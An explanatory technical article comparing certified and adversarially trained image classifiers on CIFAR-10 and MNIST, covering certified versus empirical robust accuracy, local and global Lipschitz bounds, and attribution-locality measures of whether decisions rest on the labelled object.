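# Are provably robust neural networks local? Sensitivity, features and generalisation compared with adversarially trained networks

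## Robust networks with and without a proof

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, and predicts the class with the highest score. Most such classifiers today are neural networks, and an attacker can make many of them predict a wrong class by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of countermeasures, traces the discovery to two groups that published independently in 2013 and 2014.

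The evidence that a countermeasure works is either empirical or a proof. An empirically robust network is trained against attacks, and its developers estimate its robustness by attacking it again. Wang (2023) points out in *On the Feature Alignment of Deep Vision Models* that such evidence may fail once somebody adapts an attack to the network. A provably robust network is trained or constructed so that, at many inputs, one can prove that no small change to the pixels alters the prediction. The two kinds of network may also differ in how they behave around an input, but that is a separate question and requires some definitions first.

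### Two limits on robust accuracy

Write F(x) for the list of scores that a network assigns to an input x, and f(x) for the class with the highest score. The network is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a distance, for which two measures are common. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. The maximum norm (ℓ∞) is the largest single change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, which is why radii are written as fractions such as 8/255.

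Accuracies measured at different norms or radii are not comparable, because the allowed changes to an image can differ greatly. CIFAR-10, the standard test set in this field, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, with each photograph made of 3,072 numbers. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows every number to change by up to eight steps of 1/255, which can add up to a Euclidean length of 1.74. A Euclidean radius of 36/255, or 0.141, allows all of them to change by about two thirds of a step, or a single one by 36 steps.

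Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and at which it is locally robust. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, and the worst-case computing time grows very rapidly with network size, so researchers bound it from above and below.

An attack searches the ball of radius ε around an input for an adversarial example. Finding one proves that the network is not robust there, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is robust, because the search may have been too weak. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the attack, is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), a study of training with interval bounds (IBP), uses it as an upper bound on the accuracy that verification could ever certify.

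A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the prediction. Certified accuracy counts the test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a certificate. Here the possible error runs the other way, since a proof method can fail on an input where the network is in fact robust. Certified accuracy is a lower limit. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, an attack breaks 30 of those, and a verifier finds proofs for 45. True robust accuracy then lies somewhere between 45% and 60%, and the 15 images in between are simply undecided. (A complete verifier, one that always ends with either a proof or a counterexample, would decide them all, given unlimited time.)

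Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and ease of proof do not imply each other. A network may be very hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, because the distance from an input to its decision boundary has a simple formula, but if the boundary runs close to the data, the certificates cover only tiny distances. Brau and colleagues also caution that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, which is why certified accuracy leaves out misclassified inputs.

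### Training against attacks

Adversarial training, the standard way to obtain an empirically robust network, alternates between two steps. For each training image, an attack searches for the perturbation within radius ε that most increases the loss (the training error). The usual attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the pixels by a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and brings the result back within radius ε if it has moved outside. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image.

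TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits the objective in two. One term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The other is the largest difference that an attack can find between the network's class probabilities on the unaltered image, p(x), and on a perturbed one, p(x′):

loss = cross-entropy(F(x), y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)).

Here y is the correct class, KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the weight β sets how much accuracy on clean images the developer gives up for stability.

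Both methods depend on an attack that may miss the worst perturbation, so both minimise something below the true worst-case loss. Certified training, in the common form that works with computed bounds, starts from the other end and minimises a quantity that provably lies above it:

loss found by attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss from a proven bound.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained networks of both kinds with the same seven-layer architecture. The "teacher" was trained adversarially. The "student" was trained on attacked images to match the teacher's class probabilities, with a second loss term that constrained the computed bounds on its output. The results below are for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

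| Network and radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| Student, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| Student, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At 8/255, the two limits mean that the student's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%. The teacher's limits are so far apart that they barely narrow down its true robust accuracy. The teacher withstands attacks better than the student and may well be more robust, but nobody can prove that it is.

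The "about 0" is uncertain, though, because the verifier ran on only ten images per teacher. It proved none of them robust within its limit of 1,000 seconds per image, but ten failures out of ten are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a verifier that succeeds on about a quarter of all images. The failures also don't suggest that the teacher is fragile at those inputs, because they depend on the verifier and its time limit as much as on the network.

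### Three routes to a proof, and one worked certificate

There are three main ways to certify networks of useful size. Designers can limit the network's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast its output can change as the input changes. They can pass bounds on the input through the network layer by layer to get bounds on the scores, as in the student's training above. Or they can use random smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

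The Lipschitz approach has the simplest arithmetic. The global Lipschitz constant of F is the largest value of ‖F(u) − F(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖ over all pairs of inputs u and v. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that when one function feeds into another, the constant of the combined function is at most the product of the two constants. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network, which is then called 1-Lipschitz. One way to achieve this is to use orthogonal matrices as layer weights, since they preserve lengths.

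Now take the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. Suppose someone perturbs the input of a 1-Lipschitz network by a Euclidean distance d. The list of scores can then move by at most d. The most damaging way to spend that movement is to lower the winner by d/√2 and raise the runner-up by d/√2, which is a move of length exactly d and closes the gap by √2·d. As long as √2·d is smaller than the margin, the prediction stands. Hence

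certified radius = margin / √2,

and for a network with Lipschitz constant L one divides by L as well.

A margin of 0.30 gives a certified radius of 0.30 / 1.414 = 0.212. This is more than the radius of 36/255 = 0.141 that Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, describe as common in the literature, and which requires a margin of 0.200. A radius of 72/255 = 0.282 requires a margin of 0.40, so the input does not count towards certified accuracy at that radius, even if no adversarial example exists within it.

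A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. For a standard ResNet-56, the margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the certified radius at the same image is about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. A single image doesn't show how the networks compare on average. Developers who limit the constant also have to train for wide margins, because otherwise the certified radii will be correct but close to zero.

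Certificates also depend on the program that computes them, and certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy only if that program is sound. Many implementations estimate a layer's constant by a repeated multiplication that approaches the true value from below. If the multiplication stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues recount how Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in the reference code for one type of Lipschitz network. The program certified 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at a radius within which adversarial examples demonstrably existed.

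The largest radius at which a classifier can be both accurate and robust depends on the data. Data are r-separated if any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. If a cat image and a dog image were closer than that, the balls of radius r around them would overlap, and a classifier that was correct and robust at both would have to give the points in the overlap two labels. Prach and Lampert use this reasoning in the ℓ∞ norm to infer from the existence of a robust classifier that inputs of different classes must be separated in this way. Conversely, if data are r-separated, an accurate and robust classifier exists for any radius below r. It gives every point the class of the nearest data point, which works because a point closer than r to a cat image is more than r away from every dog image. This rule requires access to every input the classifier will ever meet, so the argument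 shows that a robust classifier exists but not how to learn one.

### The present gap on CIFAR-10

*Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences under standardised attacks. Their robust accuracies in the ℓ∞ norm at radius 8/255 range from 43.21% to 70.69%, the highest being for a network from 2023. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports accuracies between 27% and 64% for another set of networks under AutoAttack at the same norm and radius. Brau and colleagues give a higher figure of 74% as the current record on CIFAR-10, but do not state its norm or radius. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the record network on 300 million generated images.

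The best certified result in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%, achieved by SortNet, a specialised 1-Lipschitz architecture. Their own student network reaches 35.84%, the best result among ReLU networks, the most common type. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also treats Lipschitz-based methods as ahead in this setting.

So the best matched figures are 70.69% accuracy under attack and 40.39% with a proof, a gap of 30 percentage points. The gap is nearer 34 points if the 74% figure also refers to 8/255.

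The 30-point gap cannot be attributed to the proof alone, because the two leading networks also differ in architecture and training. In the same-architecture comparison above, the teacher's accuracy under attack was only 6 points higher than the student's certified accuracy, although the student lost almost 20 points on unaltered images. Size and training data may account for much of the rest of the gap. But provable training may also benefit less from size and data, in which case part of the 30-point gap would result from requiring a proof. These figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

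In the Euclidean norm at 36/255, certified accuracy is far higher. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reached 73.2% with a 1-Lipschitz network of 256 million parameters, and 81.7% with one twice that size, trained with additional generated images. They give no accuracy under attack at that radius, and the Euclidean comparison in *VanillaBench* uses a radius of 0.5, three and a half times as large. But no network can be more accurate under attack than on unaltered images, and the larger network classifies 92.7% of those correctly, so its true robust accuracy lies between 81.7% and 92.7%. Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows, dropping to 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255 for the same network.

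### Four uses of the word "local"

Local robustness is the guarantee that the predicted class stays the same within distance ε of an input. Three other properties are also called "local", and we can ask whether provably and empirically robust networks differ in those.

- Local sensitivity is how much the output changes near an input, measured by the local Lipschitz constant, the same ratio as the global constant but taken only within a small ball around that input.
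- Attribution locality, a measure that Wang developed, is how far positive attribution (a score for each pixel's contribution to the output) falls inside the box drawn around the labelled object.
- A closed decision region is a class region that ends near the data instead of running to infinity.

No study appears to measure sensitivity, features and generalisation on both provably robust and adversarially trained networks under matched conditions, so we cannot assume that a finding about one kind holds for the other. Local robustness does not determine any of the three either. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is locally robust everywhere, at every radius, and the region it labels "cat" is unbounded. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 leaves every prediction and adversarial example unchanged but makes the local Lipschitz constant 100 times as large.

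## How strongly the output changes near an input

The local Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive a network is near one input. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in a ball around that input. The global constant is the largest such ratio over the whole input space, so the local constant can never exceed it. For a given norm, the global constant is fixed for each network, while the local constant also depends on the input and the radius of the ball.

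Lipschitz constants measured in different norms are not comparable. For example, if a score is the sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, raising every number by 0.01 raises the score by 30.72. The largest single change is 0.01, so the constant in the ℓ∞ norm is 30.72 / 0.01 = 3,072. The Euclidean length of the same change is 0.554, so the Euclidean constant is 55.4.

### Bounds from below and from above

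Computing either constant exactly is NP-hard, so researchers again work with upper and lower bounds. The ratio for any two inputs is a lower bound. A gradient search starts from two points, repeatedly moves them to increase the ratio, and keeps the largest ratio it finds. The norm of the gradient at a single point is also a lower bound, because the ratio for two very close points can come arbitrarily near to it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that a search may miss the steepest point, so its estimate cannot support a certificate.

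The usual upper bound is the product of the layers' constants. It holds for the whole input space but can be much too high. Huang and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand, a network with three inputs. The first layer multiplies the inputs by 3, 2 and 1 respectively, and an activation function then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The second layer repeats both steps, and the last layer adds up the three results.

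The layers have Euclidean constants of 3, 3 and √3, so the product bound is 15.6. The true global constant is 9.9. The network is steepest where no value reaches a limit, for instance at the input (0.05, 0.1, 0.5). There the output changes 9, 4 and 1 times as fast as the three inputs, so the gradient has length √98 = 9.9. The product is too high because it combines the largest amplification of each layer, and these occur for different changes. The first two layers amplify the first input most, whereas the last layer amplifies most when all three values change equally.

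Throughout the ball of radius 0.1 around the input (1, −1, 0), the first value stays at its upper limit and the second stays at 0. Only the third can vary, and it passes through the network without amplification, so the local constant is 1. The global product bound is almost 16 times as large.

Huang and colleagues turn this observation into a general method. For each input, they compute a range for every unit and find the units whose output is constant throughout the ball. They delete the matching rows and columns from the weight matrices and multiply the norms of the reduced matrices. Deleting rows or columns can never increase a matrix's norm, so the local bound is never looser than the product bound. In the small example, the local bound is exactly 1.

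*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) also makes use of units that vary only a little. Its algorithm goes through the network layer by layer. It bounds how fast each unit's input can change, and combines this with the radius of the ball to get the range in which that input must lie. This range limits the slopes the activation function can have. For example, the slope of tanh can be as high as 1, but it lies between 0.01 and 0.07 if the unit's input stays between 2 and 3. The algorithm uses the narrower range of slopes in a small optimisation problem over matrices, then moves on to the next layer. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of layers, and it gives a proven upper bound on how strongly the output changes anywhere in the ball.

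A product bound can be far larger than the gradient near an input. On a randomly generated network with 30 layers and five inputs, the product bound was 3.07·10¹⁰, about 10¹³ times the gradient norm of 0.0015 at the centre of the ball. As Xu and Sivaranjani reduced the ball's radius from 5 to 1/3125, their certified bound fell by many orders of magnitude until it came close to the gradient norm. Random weights are an extreme case, but they show that a product bound may be a poor guide to behaviour near an input.

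### A network trained to a small global bound

Wang reports all of these quantities, except an upper bound on the local constant, for ordinary networks and for provably robust GloRo Nets ("globally robust" networks). Training a GloRo Net adds an artificial class that means "no certificate". Its score equals the strongest rival class's score plus ε times an upper bound on how fast that score can gain on the top class's score as the input changes. No training image has the artificial label, so the loss falls only if the correct class's score rises above the artificial one. Training can do this by widening the margin or lowering the bound.

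The table below gives Wang's results in the Euclidean norm. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Gradient search produced both kinds of lower bound. The local figure is the mean over the test images, with a radius of 1.58 for MNIST and 0.141 for the other two sets. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Data and network | Global upper bound | Global lower bound | Mean local lower bound | Local / global lower bound |
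|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 | 12% |
| MNIST, GloRo Net | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 12,000,000 | 1,100 | 96.2 | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, GloRo Net | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 | 34% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, standard | 22,000,000 | 360 | 40.7 | 11% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, GloRo Net | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 14% |

Near the test images, the GloRo Nets' outputs change much less than the standard networks' do. On CIFAR-10, the mean lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant is 3.7 for the GloRo Net and 96.2 for the standard network, a factor of 26. The true ratio is uncertain because both figures are lower bounds, but the GloRo Net's local constant cannot exceed its global upper bound of 15.8 at any input. The standard network's mean local constant is therefore at least six times the GloRo Net's. The same argument gives a factor of at least 7 on MNIST and 3 on Tiny-ImageNet.

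The GloRo Net's slope also appears to be more uniform on CIFAR-10. Its slope near a typical image is about a third of the steepest slope found anywhere, compared with a tenth for the standard network. On Tiny-ImageNet, the difference almost disappears, with 14% for the GloRo Net and 11% for the standard network.

This second finding is much weaker than the first, because the ratio compares a mean with a maximum. The global search can also reach any point in the input space, including inputs that look nothing like photographs, so a low ratio may mean that a network is steep far from the data. The ratio also doesn't show whether the slope varies from one image to the next, which would require the spread of the local constants across images. The standard network's global constant is known only to lie between 1,100 and 12 million.

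For the GloRo Nets, the two global bounds are much closer. The lower bound reaches 83% of the upper bound on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. This closeness makes the certificates usable. By the formula in the previous section, certifying a radius of 0.141 requires a margin of about 3.2 with a constant of 15.8, but 2.4 million with the standard network's upper bound.

Local upper bounds have raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, even though the mean local figure is less than a quarter of the global upper bound. Wang reports a gain of less than one percentage point. Huang and colleagues' local bound raised the certified accuracy of a network already trained with another Lipschitz method from 51.3% to 51.8% at radius 36/255. The computable local bounds may still be far above the true local constants, or the network may be steepest at the images without a certificate.

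Training with the local bound helped more. Huang and colleagues gave each ReLU unit (which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise) a learned maximum, so that more units would be constant within the ball, and rewarded constant units during training. Certified accuracy rose to 54.3%. The global bound alone could certify 51.0% of the test images for this network, so the local bound added 3.3 points. The trained network also had more units that varied within the ball than the network from the older method, yet its local bound was tighter. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that training switched off the rows and columns that contribute most to the constant, which would mean that where the variation occurs matters more than how much there is.

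### Adversarially trained networks

Wang's table includes no adversarially trained network, so we cannot use it to judge whether a GloRo Net is flatter than one. An older study, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), compared several empirical training methods but no certified ones. It examined whether robustness must reduce accuracy, as others had conjectured, and its answer begins with a theorem about slopes.

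Suppose that the data are r-separated. The previous section described a rule that gives each point the class of the nearest data point. Yang and colleagues write such a rule as a function whose slope is known. The score of class i at x is the distance from x to the nearest possible input of that class, divided by r, and the lowest score wins. The proof has three steps:

- If x moves by a distance d, its distance from any class changes by at most d. Each score therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.
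- At an input of class y, the score for y is 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so its score is at least 2.
- A move of length r changes each score by at most 1. The correct score can rise to 1 and a rival can fall to 1, but they cannot cross.

An accurate, locally Lipschitz classifier that is robust up to radius r therefore exists. To see whether the theorem applies to real images, Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 between two training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. This separation allows a radius more than three times the usual attack radius of 0.031. On MNIST, the smallest distance between training images was 0.737, and the attack radius was 0.1. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094 after they removed three duplicate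 or very noisy images, and the attack radius was 0.031. These distances come from finite samples, but the theorem applies only if the separation holds for every input that could occur.

Yang and colleagues then compared ordinary training, two methods that penalise steep or strongly curved behaviour, adversarial training, TRADES, and robust self-training, which minimises a mixture of clean and robust losses. Adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training produced the smoothest and most robust networks. These networks also had large gaps between training and test accuracy, on unaltered images and under attack. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gaps for TRADES and robust self-training, and in some cases also made the networks smoother on test images. The researchers concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training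 methods and is not inherent in the data.

That conclusion rested on empirical estimates of the local constants, and later work has turned to proven bounds. Huang and colleagues showed the following year that a proven local bound could be computed efficiently enough to use during training. But in 2023, Wang still described the best certified accuracies as far from the 100% that the theorem shows is possible under r-separation. He suggested that part of the shortfall comes from networks being too small, citing a result by Bubeck and Sellke that smooth decision boundaries require many more parameters.

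### One direct comparison

Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, compared an adversarially trained network with one certifiably trained using interval bounds. Both had the same small architecture of two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and both were trained on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

The third network in the table is their own. They took an adversarially trained network, replaced selected ReLU units with linear functions whose slope and intercept were learnable (linearity grafting), and then continued the adversarial training. They chose mainly units that could switch on or off within the ball and that strongly influenced the next layer. The attack was projected gradient descent with 100 steps and 100 restarts. The certified accuracies were measured on the first 1,000 test images, with a time limit of 300 seconds per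 image.

| Training | Local constant (ℓ∞) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 65.95 | 80.13% | 63.00% | 36.70% |
| Certified, with interval bounds | 20.82 | 61.47% | 51.78% | 49.50% |
| Adversarial, with grafting | 16.63 | 71.09% | 56.44% | 52.00% |

Han and Kim report constants that would make the adversarially trained network 3.2 times as sensitive as the certified one, but they do not say at what radius they measured the constants or how they bounded them. In their proofs, they subtract the computed lower bound on each score from the upper bound and divide by 2ε, the width of the ball. If the figures in the table come from the same formula, they have two problems.

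The formula measures how far the score can move across the ball, which is not quite the same as its steepest slope. A score that rises sharply and falls again within the ball covers only a small range. A more serious problem is that the computed range may be wider than the true one, by an amount that depends on how the network was trained. A verifier can represent a ReLU unit exactly if the unit stays on or off throughout the ball. If the unit may switch, the verifier has to enclose it between two straight lines, which adds an error that later layers can amplify. In the adversarially trained network, 16.74% of the units could switch, compared with 1.45% in the certified network and 3.80% in the grafted one. The computed ranges are therefore probably close to the true ones for the certified network, but may be much too wide for the adversarially trained network.

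Some of the 3.2-fold difference could then reflect a difference in provability rather than sensitivity. The accuracies support this, as the lower and upper limits on true robust accuracy are 26 percentage points apart for the adversarially trained network and 2 apart for the certified one. With the same adversarial training on a larger network, only 1.5% of images could be certified, although 74% survived the attack. An upper bound on that network's constant would presumably be even looser.

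The grafted network has the lowest constant of the three, even though it was made without certified training. Certified training is therefore not necessary for a low measured constant. The grafted network also classifies almost 10 percentage points more unaltered images correctly than the certified network does. Grafting the least influential units instead gave a constant of 17.49, so the choice of units seems to have mattered less than the grafting procedure as a whole. Because the grafted network is itself provably robust, it doesn't show that an ordinary adversarially trained network can have as low a constant.

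Han and Kim list two newer certified training methods that perform better than the one in the table. With the same architecture, they reach certified accuracies of 57.00% and 58.30% and classify about 71% of unaltered images correctly. Han and Kim give no local constants for these two networks, but more units could switch in them (7.43% and 5.71%) than in the network trained with interval bounds alone, so a constant of 20.82 may not be typical of certified training.

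### Sensitivity in relation to the margin

Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive number scales its Lipschitz constants and margins by that number, but doesn't change its predictions or certified radius. Robustness therefore depends on the Lipschitz constant divided by the margin.

A constant near 100 is not in itself a sign of fragility. With r = 0.106, half the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes, the function in the theorem by Yang and colleagues has a constant of 9.4 and a margin of at least 2. Multiplying the function by ten raises the constant to 94 and the margin to at least 20, but leaves its robustness unchanged. Ordinary training favours large scores because the usual loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so some of the standard networks' steepness in Wang's table may be due to scale alone.

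The single CIFAR-10 image in the previous section illustrates how much this can matter. The margin of a standard ResNet-56 fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of 146. The margin of the 1-Lipschitz network cannot fall faster than √2 per unit of distance, so the ResNet looks about 100 times as steep. But the 1-Lipschitz network started with a margin of only 0.34. Dividing each slope by the starting margin gives 14.3 for the ResNet and at most 4.2 for the 1-Lipschitz network, so the ResNet is still more sensitive, but by a factor of at least 3.4 rather than about 100.

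Neither Wang's table nor the comparison by Han and Kim lists margins, so we cannot correct the 26-fold and 3.2-fold differences in the same way. If the constants of Han and Kim are valid upper bounds at radius 2/255, each score can move by at most 0.52 in the adversarially trained network and 0.16 in the certified one. A prediction would then be safe with a margin of 1.03 in the first network and 0.33 in the second. Whether the first network is really more fragile depends on whether its margins are three times as wide. (The last column of the table of Wang's results does not have this problem, because rescaling affects the local and the global constant equally. Its weakness is the comparison of a mean with a maximum.)

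A smaller constant also doesn't guarantee higher certified accuracy. In another version of grafting, Han and Kim selected units by their average rather than their maximum sensitivity. The resulting network had a larger constant than the network trained with interval bounds (23.60 against 20.82), but its certified accuracy was about the same (50.2% against 49.5%, a difference of seven images in 1,000).

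Xu and Sivaranjani found a closer match between constants and robustness in two small MNIST networks with the same architecture, one trained normally and the other with a penalty on the derivatives of its outputs. Neither had adversarial or certified training, and both classified at least 98% of test images correctly. At every radius from 1/256 to 1/2, the penalised network had smaller certified local constants on average over 20 sampled images, and an attack on the test set succeeded less often against it. The constants tended to vary more between images at smaller radii, since the constant for a smaller ball depends more on the individual image.

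For the penalised network, Xu and Sivaranjani also divided the margins by the local constants to obtain certified radii. On average, these were 6.14 times as large as the radii from the product bound of 236.4. A local constant holds only inside the ball it was computed for, so the certificate cannot extend beyond that ball, however wide the margin.

Dividing by the margin corrects for the scale of the scores, but not for a loose upper bound. A lower bound from gradient search avoids this problem. If an adversarially trained network's lower bound divided by its margin were greater than a certified network's upper bound divided by its margin, the adversarially trained network would be more sensitive, however loose the upper bound. Wang's figures already allow this kind of comparison between standard networks and GloRo Nets, except that the margins are missing. Han and Kim give only one constant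 for each network, so it is unclear how much of the difference between adversarial and certified training is real.

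## Whether the decision rests on the object in the image

The local Lipschitz constant does not show which pixels a network reacts to. Two networks can be equally sensitive near a photograph of a cat even if one reacts to changes in the cat and the other to changes in the sofa behind it. The second network may classify this photograph correctly and still fail on cats in other surroundings.

Wang wants networks to rely on the pixels that a person would consider relevant. Nobody can write down the function that people use to classify images, so his measure, attribution locality, uses the box around the labelled object as a proxy for those pixels.

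### Three attributions and their neighbourhoods

A pixel's importance depends on how far the image may change. Wang uses three attribution methods that cover different distances. All three use the gradient, which lists how fast the predicted class's score changes with each pixel.

- A saliency map is the gradient at the image itself. It covers only infinitesimally small changes.
- Integrated gradients cover the whole path from a baseline, usually a black image, to the image.
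- Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG), which Wang, Fredrikson and Datta introduced in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021), start from the nearest adversarial example instead and so cover the region between the image and the closest decision boundary.

The last two methods share one formula. If b is the baseline, then

attribution of pixel j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the straight line from b to x,

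where f is the score of the predicted class. The attributions of all pixels add up to the difference between the score at the image and the score at the baseline.

Suppose an image consists of a single pixel with value 0.8. The score for "cat" is four times the pixel value up to 0.5 and stays at 2 above that. The score for "dog" is always 1.6, so the network predicts "cat". The saliency is 0, because a small change to the pixel leaves the cat score at 2. With a black baseline, the integrated gradient is 2, the full rise in the cat score. The prediction changes at a pixel value of 0.4, where the cat score is 1.6, so BIG gives 2 − 1.6 = 0.4.

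With a black baseline, integrated gradients give a nearly black pixel an attribution near 0, however large its gradient. A network could therefore use noise in the black background of MNIST digits, and the attributions would barely show it.

BIG is hard to compute exactly, because finding the nearest adversarial example is as hard as certifying the network. Wang instead uses the closest one that two attacks can find. On a standard ResNet-50, the attacks succeeded for 72.1% of the images, at an average Euclidean distance of about 0.55. For the remaining images, the baseline is the last point that the first attack reached. Wang searched at larger radii for robust networks and succeeded more often, so BIG probably works better on them. It also covers a larger neighbourhood in these networks, because the decision boundary is further away.

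### The locality score

Let P_in be the sum of the positive attributions inside the box, P_out the sum of those outside, and N_in the sum of the negative attributions inside the box, with the minus sign dropped. Wang adapts three measures from the evaluation of classifiers:

precision = P_in / (P_in + P_out)

recall = P_in / (P_in + N_in)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

If the attributions are +3 and −1 inside the box and +2 outside, precision is 3/5 = 0.60, recall is 3/4 = 0.75 and F1 is 0.90/1.35 = 0.67. Negative attributions outside the box have no effect.

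Rescaling a network's scores leaves all three measures unchanged, so attribution locality avoids the scale problem of Lipschitz constants. But two networks that always make the same decisions can still differ in attribution locality, because adding the same function of the image to every class's score adds that function's gradient to the saliency map without changing any prediction or margin. Computing attributions for the margin instead of a single class's score would remove this ambiguity.

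### Standard and adversarially trained networks

Wang measured the score on 1,000 images from ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet, and left out images whose box covers 80% or more of the image. He began with five standard networks. Their accuracy on ImageNet ranges from 58.1% for SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, to 81.1% for ViT-B16, a vision transformer, which uses attention layers instead of convolutions. He used a ResNet-50 with random weights as a baseline.

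The standard networks had F1 scores near 0.5, and more accurate networks did not score noticeably higher. Only BIG separated the trained networks from the random one; with saliency maps and integrated gradients, they were hardly distinguishable.

Wang then tested adversarially trained versions of four of the five architectures, with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, because he could not find a robust SqueezeNet. With all three attributions, every robust network scored higher than every standard network. The increase was largest with integrated gradients and smallest with saliency maps. Among the robust networks, F1 also rose with robust accuracy, most clearly with BIG, less clearly with integrated gradients, and hardly at all with saliency maps.

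The difference between standard and robust networks is the more reliable of these findings, because it comes from the same architectures tested on the same images. The trend among the robust networks rests on only four networks, which would fall in the right order by chance once in 24 times. Their accuracies under AutoAttack are 25.92% for VGG16, 34.90% for ResNet-50, 37.38% for ViT-B32 and 43.04% for ViT-B16. The two most robust networks are also the two transformers, so the trend may partly reflect architecture.

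Wang concludes that networks can use the same features as people only if they are robust. The experiment supports the narrower claim that adversarial training raises the F1 score.

### What chance alone would produce

Suppose the attributions are unrelated to the object, spread evenly over the image, and positive as often as negative. Recall is then about 0.5, and precision is about the share of the image inside the box. If that share is one half, F1 is also about 0.5.

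Wang doesn't give the average size of the boxes. But with saliency maps and integrated gradients, the standard networks' precision was around 0.5, close to the random network's. If the random network's attributions are spread evenly, the boxes cover about half of the image on average, and the standard networks do no better than chance with these two attribution methods.

A higher score is harder to interpret because it can have two causes. The table shows three artificial cases for a box that covers half the image.

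| Attributions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the whole image, half of them negative | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Evenly over the whole image, all positive | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Only inside the box, half of them negative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The last two cases have the same F1 score, although one network gives the object no special weight and the other relies only on the object.

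Saliency maps often have negative values on the object for a harmless reason. The sign of a gradient shows only whether brightening a pixel would raise the score. Brightening a cat's dark pupil may lower the score for "cat", although the pupil is good evidence of a cat. If a network responds to contrast between light and dark, positive and negative values will appear side by side and recall will stay near 0.5. Wang interprets a recall of 0.5 as a nearly even mix of useful and "anti-useful" features, but this does not follow for saliency maps. The mix of signs may also be why saliency maps improved least with robust training.

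BIG has the opposite bias. An attack changes pixels in directions that tend to lower the predicted class's score, so the step back from the adversarial example to the image tends to have the same sign as the gradient. Their product is then positive both inside and outside the box. The bias should be strongest where a network is almost linear between the image and the boundary, and Wang suspects that robust networks are closer to linear there. Among the standard networks, recall with BIG rose with accuracy, but precision did not. Wang discounts the rise in recall because positive attributions were as common outside the box as inside.

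The robust networks' advantage may likewise come partly from more uniform signs rather than from attributions moving onto the object. Precision could separate the two effects, since a change from mixed to uniform signs leaves it at 0.5 in the table, but Wang reports precision and recall separately only for the standard networks.

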